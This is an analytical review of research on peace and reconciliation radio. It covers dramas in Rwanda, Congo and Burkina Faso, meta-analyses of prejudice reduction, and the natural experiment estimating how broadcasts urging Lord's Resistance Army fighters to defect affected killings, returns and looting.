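The format may matter too. Bilali argues that fiction can raise sensitive subjects without telling people what to think, and that listeners absorbed in a story produce fewer counterarguments. A talk show that openly asks people to consider the other side gives them something to argue with. Bilali also cites the Congo experiment to warn that open discussion can escalate conflict soon after violence. That advice fits poorly with Musekeweya itself, whose characters hold many such discussions across the village divide.

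Researchers rarely study what happens after listeners take a message home. Larson and Lewis (2024) set out to do so in four Ugandan villages near the borders with South Sudan and Congo, where they tried to improve attitudes towards refugees. They measured attitudes immediately and again later, because they reasoned that whether an effect lasts may depend on what villagers say to each other afterwards.

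### Questions in a character's voice

Randomizing a national broadcast is difficult once most of the country listens to it. Bilali and the psychologist Johanna Vollhardt got around this with priming, which means bringing something to people's minds just before measuring their answers. In *Priming Effects of a Reconciliation Radio Drama on Historical Perspective-Taking* (2013), they played a recorded questionnaire to 842 Rwandans. Some heard the questions in the voice of a main character from Musekeweya, and others heard them from an unknown actor. People who heard the character were more willing to consider other perspectives on the history of the conflict. They also expressed less mistrust of the other group and engaged less in competitive victimhood, the claim that one's own group has suffered more.

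The design is inexpensive and randomly assigns which voice each person hears, but it measures the effect of hearing a character's voice, not the effect of following a drama for a year. Regular listeners in both groups have already undergone any lasting change from the drama, so comparing them cancels out that change and leaves only the extra effect of the voice. A drama that had permanently changed everyone's views might therefore show no priming effect, since listeners would need no reminder, while one that had changed nobody's views could show a large effect if people liked the character and gave answers they thought the character would approve of.

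A positive result shows that the drama has left associations in people's minds that can affect their answers, at least during an interview. It cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist after a quarrel with a neighbour. The researchers recruited people by approaching them in public places, which further limits the result.

In *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015), Bilali and Vollhardt applied the priming method to 1,522 people in North and South Kivu, in eastern Congo, where violence was continuing. The drama was *Kumbuka Kesho* ("Remembering Tomorrow"), which aims to prevent violence and offers role models for doing so. Reminding people of the drama made them more likely to see other groups as fellow victims and less likely to see their own group's suffering as unique. The reminder also reduced social distance,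 but it increased support for conforming to leaders and weakened the belief that discussions between groups can solve a community's problems.

The effect on conformity conflicts with the best-supported result from Rwanda, that listeners became more willing to voice disagreement. The difference could come from the setting. People who live near armed groups may cling to their leaders when something reminds them of the conflict, whereas Rwandans in 2005 were remembering a war that had ended. It could also come from the method, because a prime reminds listeners of everything they associate with a drama, including its villains and its fighting. The unwelcome findings suggest that people were not simply trying to please the character, since they would then have moved towards the drama's message on every question.

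Bilali and Vollhardt then held six focus groups with 51 people to understand the mixed results. They concluded that approaches that improve relations after violence ends may work less well while it continues.

### A drama against extremism in 132 villages

The largest of these trials took place in Seno, a province in the Sahel region of Burkina Faso, where armed groups including al-Qaeda affiliates operate. The American aid agency USAID paid for the programme, and the non-profit Equal Access International ran it. Bilali (2019) reported the results in *'Voices for Peace' Impact Evaluation of a Radio Drama*. Her team surveyed 22 randomly selected people in each of 132 villages and districts, then randomly assigned the villages either to the drama, *Wuro Potal*, or to life as usual. People in the drama villages were invited to weekly listening sessions for 12 weeks, where they heard 52 episodes,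 six months' worth of the series.

The Burkina Faso trial had 22 people per village. If ρ is 0.05, the illustrative value also used for Rwanda, correcting for neighbours who answer alike divides the sample by 2.05. The 2,904 participants would then provide about as much information as 1,417 independent ones, compared with 163 in Paluck's experiment, so the trial largely avoids the problem of having few groups.

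The drama made listeners less inclined to justify violence and more willing to work with the police and security forces. They were also more likely to name governance and insecurity as priorities for the government, and more confident that they and their community could bring about change. A summary on DRG Links, a website for work on democracy and governance, calls the effect on justifying extremist violence "very small".

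As in Rwanda, the drama did not change beliefs about the causes of violence. Listeners became more willing to help the police, but their trust in the police did not change, nor did their belief that working with them makes people safer. They may have learned what a responsible villager is supposed to do, much as Rwandan listeners seem to have learned that one should speak up, or they may have learned what the visitors wanted to hear.

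The design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Unlike the control villages in Rwanda, those in Burkina Faso had no sessions, so the effect of the drama is mixed with the effect of 12 weeks of organised attention. The trial also measured intentions, and people who tell an interviewer they would report a suspicious stranger may not do so in a province where armed groups retaliate.

Bilali argues that the study may instead have underestimated the drama's effect. Participants heard it before it aired, so their families and friends had not heard it and could not discuss it with them. Nor could participants assume that the whole village was hearing the same story, which is one way a broadcast changes perceived norms. Listeners discussed extremism with others in the community no more than the control group did. If the drama can change answers without that extra conversation, conversation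 may matter less than Paluck suspected, although participants did discuss the episodes during the sessions.

A smaller experiment by Bilali compared an episode that modelled constructive action with one in which people took no action. Listeners to the first episode were more willing to address grievances and had more faith in what a community could achieve together, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Rezarta Bilali finds social messaging soap operas can prevent violence*. These experiments measured attitudes and intentions rather than violent acts, so they do not establish the headline's claim that soap operas can prevent violence.

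### What the pooled results show

The most relevant review is *Strengthening intergroup social cohesion in fragile situations* (2021), published by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and reviews studies of development programmes. Sonnenfeld, Doherty and colleagues screened 77,017 records and kept 24 studies of programmes meant to improve relations between groups, including school lessons, dialogues and joint projects as well as media. Across 796 estimates, the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10). On a yes-or-no question, that would raise the share of favourable answers from 50% to about 53%.

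Only five of the studies concerned media, and four of those tested radio dramas. Sonnenfeld and colleagues pooled three studies for each outcome in the table and checked how much each average depended on any single study. Positive numbers mean change in the direction the makers wanted.

| Outcome | Average of three studies (95% interval) | Study left out | Average of the other two (95% interval) |
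|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | Burundi | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| Acceptance of marriage between groups | 0.26 (−0.13 to 0.66) | Congo | 0.42 (0.02 to 0.83) |
| Openness to several points of view | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.17) | Congo | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) |
| Less belief that one's own group suffered most | 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.21) | Congo | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.23) |
| Recognition that other groups suffered too | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.17) | Burundi | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |

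Only the average estimate for trust is clearly above zero, and it depends on the Burundi study, which was not randomized. Bilali and her colleagues compared listeners of the reconciliation drama *Murikira Ukuri* with non-listeners. According to Bilali's summary, *Narrative intervention*, listeners reported more trust in the other group and less social distance, and were less likely to think their own group superior. But people who chose to listen may have been more trusting to begin with. The other two trust estimates, both from Rwanda, are positive, but their intervals include zero.

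Sonnenfeld and colleagues suggest that radio dramas may help after a conflict but not during one, because three of the averages rise clearly above zero when they leave out the Congo priming study. This is plausible, and Bilali and Vollhardt think so too. But it rests on one study in one country, and each new average combines only two studies, which Sonnenfeld and colleagues say elsewhere in the review is too few to give confidence in a pooled result. Of the three studies, the Congo one also had the best result on recognising other groups' suffering.

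The Congo study's results are in some doubt. Bilali and Vollhardt report that the prime reduced the sense that one's own group had suffered uniquely. In the review, the same study shows a slight increase, with an interval that includes zero. Different statistical adjustments or a reversed sign in one of the calculations could explain the disagreement.

Two of the most informative experiments, the Congo talk show and the trial in Burkina Faso, are missing from the averages. The reviewers left out trials that measured only the extra effect of one version of a programme over another, which would exclude the Congo study. This rule is reasonable for estimating what a programme does compared with nothing, but it removes the clearest evidence that adding something to a peace programme can do harm. Among the 24 studies they did include, Sonnenfeld and colleagues rated all three by Bilali and her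 colleagues as having a high risk of bias, and Paluck's Rwandan experiment as raising some concerns.

Reviews of prejudice reduction in general report larger average effects. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis of field experiments since 2009, covers 34 interventions or versions of interventions and 7,522 participants, and puts the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, about six times the 3ie figure. The gap may partly reflect a real difference, since trust is probably harder to build in places with recent or continuing violence. Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, probably also contributes.

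In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice from 2007 to 2019 and found "troubling indications" of publication bias that may exaggerate the effects. Landmark studies often found limited effects, and 76% of the 418 experiments tested light-touch interventions whose long-term impact is unclear. Paluck and colleagues concluded that much of this research is poorly suited to producing practical recommendations.

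In research on contact between groups, the average effect is much smaller when researchers must commit to their outcomes in advance. A meta-analysis of 515 studies found that in-person contact reduced prejudice by 0.43 standard deviations. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, included only outcomes that researchers had registered beforehand and found an effect of 0.08, equivalent to moving a yes-or-no answer from 50% to 54%. There are too few registered trials of peace radio to repeat this analysis, but 0.08 is close to what the 3ie review found for radio dramas on most outcomes.

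Self-reports are another source of exaggeration. Two studies in the 3ie review measured willingness to help both by asking people and by watching how they behaved in games with real stakes, and both found larger effects on what people said than on what they did. Few of the peace media studies measured behaviour. Paluck recorded the discussions of the stereo in Rwanda and the donations in Congo. A study of a messaging campaign in Mozambique, also covered by the 3ie review, used a game in which players could destroy another person's money, and it found no reliable effect. The five studies in the review that asked about support for violence or extremism also found no change on average, with a pooled estimate of 0.00 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

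Some newer experiments are even shorter. In a 2025 study in rural Tanzania, Groves and Nyambo played a 90-second radio drama to a random subset of 1,009 people to see whether it made them more willing to report domestic violence. The study tests whether a story can change answers given minutes later, so it cannot show the effects of a series that people follow for years.

Media experiments can measure behaviour on a large scale when the behaviour leaves records. In another trial in Burkina Faso, researchers gave radios to randomly chosen women who had none and randomly chose 8 of 16 community stations to carry a family-planning campaign for two and a half years. Women in the campaign areas were 5.9 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception, according to The Communication Initiative, and family-planning consultations rose by 32% at clinics near the campaign's stations. There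 was also some evidence that women who received a radio but not the campaign moved towards more conservative gender norms, since they heard everything else on the air. To measure effects on violence in the same way, researchers need a conflict where attacks are frequent and someone records them.

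## The natural experiment on messages urging Lord's Resistance Army fighters to defect

From 2008 the LRA attacked villages often, and a database called the LRA Crisis Tracker recorded where and when. Armand and colleagues combined these records with a map of the radio signals that carried defection messages, and estimated how violence changed in each place as the messages reached it.

Armand and colleagues circulated a first draft in 2017, revised it heavily by July 2018 and published the article in the American Economic Review in 2020. In every version, killing fell where messaging was heavier. But their estimate of the deaths prevented roughly halved between 2018 and 2020, and an early finding that the LRA responded by abducting more people no longer appeared after the first revision.

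### Stations, attacks and squares on a map

The researchers surveyed the managers of the stations known to have broadcast defection messages to the LRA. They asked where each antenna stood, how tall and powerful it was, and how many minutes of these messages the station aired each day. Between 2008 and 2015, 19 stations with 21 antennas broadcast the messages. They aired an average of about 80 minutes a day and gave far more time to personal appeals than to practical instructions on where to surrender. The study leaves out the earlier years in Uganda because data on those broadcasts were unreliable and the stations had stopped them in 2006 for the peace talks.

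Two organisations, Invisible Children and The Resolve, set up the Crisis Tracker. It draws on news reports, charities, governments and a network of local sources, some linked by high-frequency radio. Over the eight years it recorded 3,137 deaths and 2,073 returnees in the study area. Returnees are adults and children who left the LRA willingly, including people who escaped from captivity, but not members whom soldiers captured or civilians whom the LRA released. Armand and colleagues checked the deaths against two other databases, ACLED and UCDP, which don't have the same detail on returnees, abductions or looting.

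The grid has 7,575 squares, each 14 kilometres wide, and eight years of data on each make 60,600 observations. Nearly all of these observations have zero deaths. The average is 0.05 deaths per square per year, and the highest is 184. Defection messages reached about 1,500 squares at some point.

### How the researchers measured messaging

For each square *i* in each year *t*, messaging intensity is

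*D*ᵢₜ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼₜ × *h*ⱼₜ

where *c* is the share of the square that station *j* covers and *h* is the daily time that the station gives to defection messages. Suppose one station covers a whole square and broadcasts 60 minutes of messages a day, while another covers half of it and broadcasts 40 minutes. The intensity is 60 + 20 = 80 minutes. Across all squares and years the average was only 3.5 minutes, because most squares had no signal, and the standard deviation was 19 minutes. When Armand and colleagues report the effect of "one standard deviation" more messaging, they mean roughly 20 more minutes a day in a fully covered square.

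The number of hours of messages a square receives varies for three reasons. Hills block the signal in some squares but not in others at the same distance. Stations opened, expanded or, in two cases, stopped for technical reasons, one of them after a lightning strike. The signals of different stations also overlap in unplanned ways, so one square may receive two hours of messages while its neighbour receives one.

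Airtime for defection messages is less accidental than the terrain, because a station manager can broadcast more of them when the LRA comes near. Armand and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the share of each square that had a signal, and deaths still fell. They predicted coverage with a standard engineering model rather than measuring reception on the ground, so some squares counted as covered may have had poor sound.

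### The equation

The main equation is

ln(1 + *y*ᵢₜ) = α*D*ᵢₜ + β*X*ᵢₜ + γᵢ + δᵣₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is the number of deaths (or returnees, or raids) in square *i* in year *t*, and α is the effect of messaging, which the study estimates. The term γᵢ controls for fixed features of a square, such as its hills, its forest and its distance from a border. The term δᵣₜ controls for whatever happened across each of eight large regions in a given year, such as a lull in the fighting. *X* contains weather, crop prices and the distance to active antennas, and *u* is the unexplained remainder.

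The equation compares the change in deaths in a square after its signal strengthened with the change that same year in other squares of the region that were equally far from an antenna. 3ie's evidence map classifies the work of Armand and colleagues as fixed-effects estimation, the usual name for this method.

To check how much of the result comes from terrain, Armand and colleagues calculated what each station would cover if the land were flat and controlled for it. The estimated effect on deaths did not change, which suggests that the position and power of the antennas do not explain it. They also report that this hypothetical coverage is only weakly correlated with actual messaging intensity. However, for squares within 100 kilometres of an antenna, they give the correlation as 0.08 in the main text and 0.36 in the appendix. If the higher figure is right, terrain explains less of the difference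 in messaging intensity between nearby squares than the main text implies.

### Fewer deaths, a few more returnees and more looting

The table gives the 2018 estimates for one standard deviation more messaging, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses the previous year's messaging instead of the current year's.

| Outcome | Effect of this year's messaging | Effect of last year's messaging |
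|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −0.027 (0.005) | −0.035 (0.006) |
| Returnees | +0.009 (0.004) | +0.005 (0.004) |
| People abducted | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.011 (0.006) |
| Attacks on civilians | −0.010 (0.004) | −0.020 (0.005) |
| Clashes with security forces | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.011 (0.003) |
| Looting | +0.016 (0.004) | +0.012 (0.004) |

Armand and colleagues interpret these as percentage changes, such as 3% fewer deaths and 1% more returnees. The fall in deaths is the firmest result. It also appears in the UCDP data (−0.025) and, more weakly, in ACLED (−0.016).

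The effects grew with the amount of messaging. Less than half an hour of messaging a day made little difference. With more than an hour a day at full coverage, there were 14.7% fewer deaths, 6.0% more returnees and 9.7% more looting than with no messaging. A campaign that broadcasts only briefly each day across a large territory might therefore achieve almost nothing.

The evidence is weakest for the campaign's direct aim, which was to bring people home. The estimate for returnees is just over twice its standard error, and it is no longer reliable when the researchers use the previous year's messaging instead of the current year's. When they include messaging in surrounding squares, the effect of a square's own messaging drops to zero, and the surrounding squares show a positive effect of borderline reliability. They suggest that people heard the message in one square and came out in another.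 This is plausible for groups that moved camp every night or two, but it also means that 14-kilometre squares are too small to trace who left because of what they heard.

Most of the extra returns involved one or two people. Departures of three or more did not reliably increase. Armand and colleagues conclude that LRA members passed the messages on to one another but decided individually whether to leave, which makes sense in a group where confiding in the wrong comrade could get someone killed.

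Several checks suggest that the messages mattered, not just the presence of a radio station. The same stations' news, religious and entertainment programmes had no effect on LRA killings. Violence by other armed groups barely changed where exposure to the messages was high. Attacks by the LRA fell more than attacks on it.

The study cannot show which part of a message worked, such as whether a fighter left because his mother forgave him or because he learned where the UN base was. Stations that broadcast emotional appeals from relatives also tended to broadcast instructions for surrender, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.96.

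### Why "3% fewer deaths" and "42% fewer deaths" are both in the same draft

In the 2018 draft, 20 more minutes of messages lowers deaths by 3%, and more than an hour lowers them by about 15%. Yet the draft's estimate for the whole campaign is a 33% to 42% reduction in deaths, although the average square received only 3.5 minutes a day. These estimates conflict because a campaign can't reduce total deaths by a larger percentage than it reduces them in the places where it is strongest.

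The "1 +" inside the logarithm explains most of this. The researchers add one because zero has no logarithm, and nearly every square had zero deaths. The coefficient therefore gives the percentage change in *one plus the number of deaths*, not in deaths. Where almost no deaths are expected, a fall of 0.027 in the logarithm is a fall of about 0.027 deaths a year, or about half the average of 0.05. Squares where the LRA was active had more deaths to begin with, so the proportional fall there would be smaller, but it could still be far more than 3%.

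Because they use the logarithm, the main estimates also give the first death in a square more weight than any later one. A move from no deaths to one raises the logarithm by 0.69, about as much as a move from 50 deaths to 100. A massacre of 100 people in a square with no other deaths raises it by 4.6, only about seven times as much as a single murder.

To estimate total lives saved, Armand and colleagues switched to the raw number of deaths, which is dominated by massacres. The two methods measure different things, and the totals depend heavily on a small number of days when many people were killed.

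### How many deaths and how many returnees

To calculate the totals, the researchers estimated the equation on plain counts, set messaging to zero everywhere while leaving everything else unchanged, and compared the predicted number of deaths with the actual number. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times, with coefficients drawn at random from the range that the standard errors allow, to see how much the result varied.

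| Outcome, 2008–2015 | Recorded | Predicted without messages | Difference | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (Crisis Tracker) | 3,137 | 5,376 | −2,239 | 898 |
| Deaths (UCDP) | 3,348 | 5,570 | −2,222 | 1,117 |
| Deaths (ACLED) | 5,263 | 7,849 | −2,586 | 1,848 |
| Returnees | 2,073 | 1,553 | +520 | 273 |
| Attacks on civilians | 989 | 1,139 | −150 | 184 |
| Looting raids | 1,158 | 627 | +531 | 174 |

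The headline range of 2,222 to 2,586 fewer deaths reflects only the differences between estimates from three databases, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger. Within two standard deviations, the Crisis Tracker estimate runs from about 450 to about 4,000 deaths prevented, and the ACLED range includes zero. The range for returnees just reaches zero. Looting is the only outcome in the table whose range is well away from zero.

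The published figures are lower than the draft's. *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and brought home 297 of the 2,073 people who returned. These figures are preferable because they come from the peer-reviewed version. If the Crisis Tracker's count of deaths did not change between the draft and the published version, 1,151 fewer deaths would be a reduction of about 27%. The 297 returnees are 14% of the total, down from 25% in the draft.

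Neither the summary nor the published abstract explains the change. Both versions record the same number of returnees, so for returnees the revision probably changed the model or the prediction, not the records. The new figures fall within the draft's uncertainty. The new estimate for deaths, 1,151, is about 1.2 standard deviations below the old one, and the new estimate for returnees, 297, is about 0.8 below. The revision is therefore compatible with the draft, and it shows how imprecise these estimates are. The researchers have since replaced the figure of 2,000 or more lives saved.

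### Three versions of what the LRA did in response

| Version | Abductions | Looting | Deaths prevented | Returnees due to the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | More | More, to reward members | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| July 2018 draft | No reliable change | More, mainly to survive | 2,222 to 2,586 | 520 of 2,073 |
| 2020 article | Not in the abstract or summary | Not in the abstract or summary | 1,151 | 297 of 2,073 |

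In the 2017 draft, Armand and colleagues described an armed group that abducted replacements when radio messages led members to defect, and looted more to keep the rest loyal. If that were right, the group would have abducted another family's child for each person who came home, and counting only returnees would badly overstate the campaign's benefit.

The 2018 version no longer found an increase in abductions. The estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant, but it was negative and significant when the previous year's messaging was used. The reason for the change is not clear from either draft. However, the 2018 appendix reports that looting raids in which the LRA also abducted someone became more frequent where messaging was heavier (+0.008, with a standard error of 0.002). The Crisis Tracker counts even abductions that last a few hours, so the LRA may have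 seized more villagers to carry food without keeping more of them as recruits. This is a guess, but it would fit both the rise in such raids and the lack of an increase in total abductions.

In the 2018 totals, messages account for 531 of the 1,158 recorded raids, or nearly half. To find out why looting increased, Armand and colleagues looked at what the raiders took. A group that loots to reward its members should take more of everything, while a hungry group should mostly take food. Looting rose for most goods but much more for food, so they lean towards survival as the motive but don't rule out reward.

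Armand and colleagues also argue that the raids were not revenge, because violence during looting did not increase. This is true of killing, but raids with at least one injury rose slightly, and raids with an abduction rose by more. Overall, the LRA carried out fewer raids that killed someone and more raids that killed nobody. Villagers were less likely to be killed but more likely to lose their harvest, and the researchers recommend that defection campaigns come with measures against looting. The published abstract lists the falls in deaths, attacks and clashes but does not mention looting, the main harm from the messages.

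### Cotton, groundnuts and the pull of civilian life

Economists have long argued over how crop prices affect wars. When the price of a crop that poor farmers grow by hand rises, farming pays better and fighting becomes less attractive. But when goods are easy to seize, a higher price gives armed groups more reason to fight for them. Armand and colleagues asked whether prices also change how well defection messages work.

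The researchers listed the crops and minerals that matter in the four countries, then used LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps only the variables that help to predict an outcome, to select those that helped to predict deaths. It kept cotton and groundnut oil. Each square's price shock is the share of its land under the crop multiplied by the year's change in the world price, which local farmers are too few to influence.

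Higher cotton prices were associated with fewer deaths and a stronger effect of the messages. A typical rise increased the effect of 20 extra minutes from about 3% to about 4%. Higher groundnut prices were associated with more deaths and a weaker effect, and a typical rise lowered it to about 2%.

The researchers conclude that economic incentives help determine whether the messages work. But the theory they set out predicts that higher prices for annual crops should reduce conflict, and cotton and groundnuts are both annual crops, so it doesn't explain why their results were opposite. The American Economic Association notes that the researchers could not pinpoint the reason. Returnees' response to the messages was also no stronger when cotton prices rose, although it should have been if cotton worked by making civilian life more attractive.

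The price results also have a statistical problem. The researchers used LASSO to select these two crops because they predicted deaths, then tested their effect on deaths in the same dataset, which tends to exaggerate the crops' importance. The results are best taken as a reason to study what awaits fighters at home, not as a forecast that a cotton boom will bring the fighters home.

### Did deaths fall because people left?

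The campaign was meant to reduce deaths by encouraging people to leave the LRA, which would shrink it. To test whether this worked, Armand and colleagues used messaging intensity as an instrument. They isolated the variation in returnees that messaging intensity predicts and estimated how deaths changed with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in returnees, about 13.7%, was associated with 19.4% fewer deaths, 4.3% fewer attacks on civilians and 17.1% more looting. It had no reliable effect on abductions or clashes.

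The method is valid only if messages affect deaths solely through returnees. The study's results count against this, since messages reduced clashes with security forces but returnees did not. In one broadcast the researchers quote, a former member asks an LRA commander to bring his soldiers out and to look after them so that they commit no crimes. This suggests another route, since a commander considering surrender might well stop killing some months before surrendering. Civilians can also hear the radio, and the researchers cite a study from South Sudan in which the messages made people more afraid of an LRA attack. Frightened villagers may move away or keep watch, which would reduce deaths even if nobody defects.

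Armand and colleagues tested whether their results held if the messages also had a direct effect of up to 15% of their total effect. The result for deaths did, with an interval from 8% to 32% fewer. However, the 15% limit is a choice, and the data don't rule out a direct effect of half the total. Messaging also predicts returnees only just strongly enough for this purpose. The usual test statistic is 11.3, and researchers generally want at least 10.

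In the 2018 draft, the campaign prevented 2,239 deaths and produced 520 returnees, or 4.3 deaths prevented per returnee. The published figures give 3.9. This ratio would be high even if every returnee had been a fighter, and many were abductees, some of them children. Either a few of the people who left were unusually dangerous, or their departure disrupted the groups they left, or the messages prevented killing in ways unrelated to people leaving. The last explanation seems at least as likely as the other two. If it is right, the campaign was no less worthwhile, but the number of returnees is a poor measure of the messages' effect.

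### Stations that followed the violence

The UN and Invisible Children did not choose station locations at random. They expanded radio where the LRA was operating, and the main expansion began around 2010, after the LRA's reprisals for the December 2008 attack on its camps. Massacres on that scale seldom continue in one place, if only because the survivors flee. If stations tended to open near massacre sites, deaths there would have fallen afterwards even without the radio.

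Comparing squares at the same distance from an antenna is the main protection against mistaking a general decline in violence for an effect of the radio messages. If deaths fell around a new station simply because the worst was over, they should have fallen behind the ridge as well as in front of it. The argument is good, and the estimates also hold up when the researchers let rugged and flat squares follow different trends.

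Armand and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they moved the antennas to random places on the map 250 times, kept the real dates and broadcasting hours, and estimated the effect of these imaginary stations. The average effect was zero, and in 90% of the runs the coefficient for deaths lay between −0.005 and +0.003, compared with −0.027 for the real stations. So a general decline over the years in which radio expanded did not produce the result. The test is less informative about whether the result arose because real stations stood near past massacres, since a random station usually stands where the LRA had never killed many people. The imaginary stations' estimated effects on returnees are consistent with this limitation, as they vary only about a quarter as much as the real estimate's standard error would imply.

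A better test would be to check whether deaths in a square were already falling in the years before its signal arrived. The 2018 draft reports no such test for violence. It reports that the later spread of messaging was unrelated to wealth, education or fertility in earlier household surveys, but those surveys covered very few places in the study area. The test should now be possible, because Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2021) have made the published article's files public in *Data and Code for: The Reach of Radio*.

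### Troops, leaflets and better reporting

Ugandan soldiers were hunting the LRA in the same years, so their operations could explain the effects attributed to radio. Armand and colleagues argue that soldiers would have no reason to patrol in the pattern of a radio signal, which can be strong on one side of a hill and absent on the other. They also found fewer recorded attacks by security forces where messaging was heavier, and their estimate of the effect on deaths did not change when they controlled for the presence of troops. But they could identify troops only from events, violent or not, recorded in ACLED and UCDP, so they would have missed any patrol that neither database recorded.

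Fliers raise a similar problem. According to Invisible Children (2014), the charity dropped defection fliers from the air and handed them out in LRA-affected areas, alongside the "come home" broadcasts. It credited its messaging as a whole for the return of almost 100 people in the summer of 2014. The intensity measure includes only radio, so if the charity dropped more fliers where people could also hear the broadcasts, some of the radio's apparent effect is due to the fliers.

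Differences in reporting may also distort the results, because people are more likely to report an incident where radio and other media are present. The researchers expect this to make them underestimate the effect of messaging. They are right about deaths, which fell with messaging even though better reporting would raise the count. But returnees and looting both rose with messaging, and they would also appear to rise if a new station only made news easier to report. There is no second database to check these two outcomes against. The reporting problem is therefore a further reason to trust the fall in deaths more than the rise in returnees.

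The 60,600 observations also come from only 21 antennas. When a station opens, hundreds of squares gain a signal on the same day, so their outcomes, like those of 40 neighbours in one Rwandan village, may not be independent. Armand and colleagues allow for this by treating squares within 100 kilometres as related. But the average signal reached about 100 kilometres in every direction, so two squares on opposite sides of an antenna can share a station and still be treated as independent. The researchers report similar results with other distances, but the standard errors may still somewhat understate the uncertainty.

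The messages may also have shifted some killings elsewhere instead of preventing them. The researchers found no sign that messaging in one square changed the number of deaths in squares up to about 55 kilometres away, which makes shifts over short distances unlikely. But LRA groups could travel much further than that, so the estimate of deaths prevented may be too high.

### Nobody saw who was listening

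The study relates radio signals to violence but did not observe who listened. Its estimates are averages over everyone in a square, whether or not they had a radio, and nobody knows how many LRA members were in any square in a given year. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people persuaded among those the messages reached who were not already convinced. The conclusion that most LRA members heard the broadcasts is inferred from what former members said after leaving, which leaves out those who heard the messages and stayed.

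## What returnees, broadcasters and field researchers say about the defection messages

The natural experiment found fewer deaths where defection messaging was heavier, but it could not show what fighters thought of the messages. The main sources on that are people who left the LRA, the broadcasters, and a few researchers who interviewed both. Many of them wanted the messages to work. Lancaster and Cakaj wrote their report for The Resolve, which campaigned against the LRA, and Invisible Children, which ran defection programmes itself, paid part of the cost. Their report is still the most detailed account of how the messages came across inside the group, and Lancaster and Cakaj are blunt about where the campaign was failing.

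### What a fighter needed to hear

All 22 former members in Lancaster and Cakaj's interviews said that the LRA had abducted them and that they had often thought about escaping. Ten had already tried and failed, and had been severely beaten for it. Fear of what would happen after they escaped held them back. Ugandans feared the villagers and soldiers of the countries they would have to cross, the long walk through the forest, the Ugandan army, and having nothing to live on at home. Some escapees waved white flags from the roadside or wrote letters to village leaders, but most got no reply. Three asked cattle herders for good clothes so they would not look like fighters.

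Lancaster and Cakaj therefore wanted broadcasters to spend less time urging people to leave and more time explaining where to go, how to get there and how to behave on reaching a village. Stations gave far more time to personal appeals than to these instructions.

Hearing a friend on air gave fighters evidence against their commanders' claim that the army killed anyone who surrendered. One Ugandan, captured by park rangers in Congo in May 2013, said that this claim had frightened people out of thinking about leaving and that the programmes had shown it to be false. Commanders then said instead that the authorities killed defectors after recording them, or poisoned them slowly. Lancaster and Cakaj advised broadcasters to put each new returnee on air at once, and to include proof of the date when using someone who had left earlier.

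The speakers fighters believed seem to have changed over time. *Ugandan radio wins the war against rebels* (Selva 2005) quotes Kenneth Banya, once Kony's chief military adviser, as saying he had trusted the former commanders he heard on air because "these men are not liars". By 2013, Lancaster and Cakaj found that senior men who had left long ago had little credibility because LRA commanders described them as paid spies or prisoners. Almost all their interviewees preferred to hear from friends from the bush and fellow abductees. Speakers with ties to the Ugandan government could do more harm than good. Listeners were also quick to suspect coercion, so unscripted speech worked better than a prepared text.

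Lancaster and Cakaj also advised against attacking Kony in the messages, because many fighters still revered or feared him. Broadcasters did not always follow this advice. In a message that Invisible Children published in translation in 2013, a commander who had escaped after 15 years told Kony that the spirit possessing him was evil and that he should pray to be rid of it. The commander softened this by adding that people respected Kony and that he too could be forgiven. Lancaster and Cakaj based their advice on interviews, and nobody appears to have tested whether one kind of message works better than another.

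### How commanders fought the broadcasts

By 2005, according to Selva, Kony had responded to the broadcasts by banning all but his most senior commanders from listening to the radio. Banya said he and others secretly passed the messages on to younger fighters. Lancaster and Cakaj heard of similar evasions years later. Commanders told their troops that the leaflets carried a poison that soaked through the skin, but some people hid them and showed them to friends. Fighters and "wives" who prepared officers' food sometimes overheard a programme. The ban weakened as the groups became smaller and lost touch with Kony.

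Lancaster and Cakaj suggested aiming many radio messages at senior officers by name, since those officers might be the only people listening. A named officer might defect, or might fear losing Kony's trust. If he stayed, Kony might demote, punish or kill him. Lancaster and Cakaj call that far less ideal than a peaceful defection but note that it would also weaken the LRA.

The LRA also committed atrocities, partly to make villagers hate its members so that escapees would have nowhere safe to go. In September 2002 it burned down Radio Wa in Lira, which was broadcasting appeals to come home. Yet only three months later, Kony called Mega FM in Gulu, which was making the same appeals. In *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, the researcher Scott Ross could not fully explain the difference, but he suggests that the LRA's leaders knew some of Mega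 FM's staff from earlier peace efforts, whereas the group had little history in Lira.

Many fighters were out of FM range. In 2013 Lancaster and Cakaj mapped FM coverage against the LRA's movements and found large gaps. They also found that some stations carried the messages for only an hour twice a week. They put Radio Zereda's radius at about 55 kilometres, far below the 2011 estimate of almost 200. Shortwave broadcasts from Kampala reached the whole area. The natural experiment cannot detect any effect of the shortwave broadcasts because it relies on differences in coverage between squares.

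### Returnees who credited the radio

The most quoted figure on the messages comes from Invisible Children (2014), which stated that 89% of LRA returnees called them influential in their decision to escape. The charity ran the programmes and gave the figure in a post asking for donations, without saying how many people it had asked, when, or how it worded the question. *Radio shows target LRA fighters* (Sai, 2011) reports that the peace-building charity Conciliation Resources interviewed 39 returnees in northern Uganda, and 35 said that radio programmes had influenced them most. That is 89.7%, so the two figures may have the same origin, though neither source confirms this.

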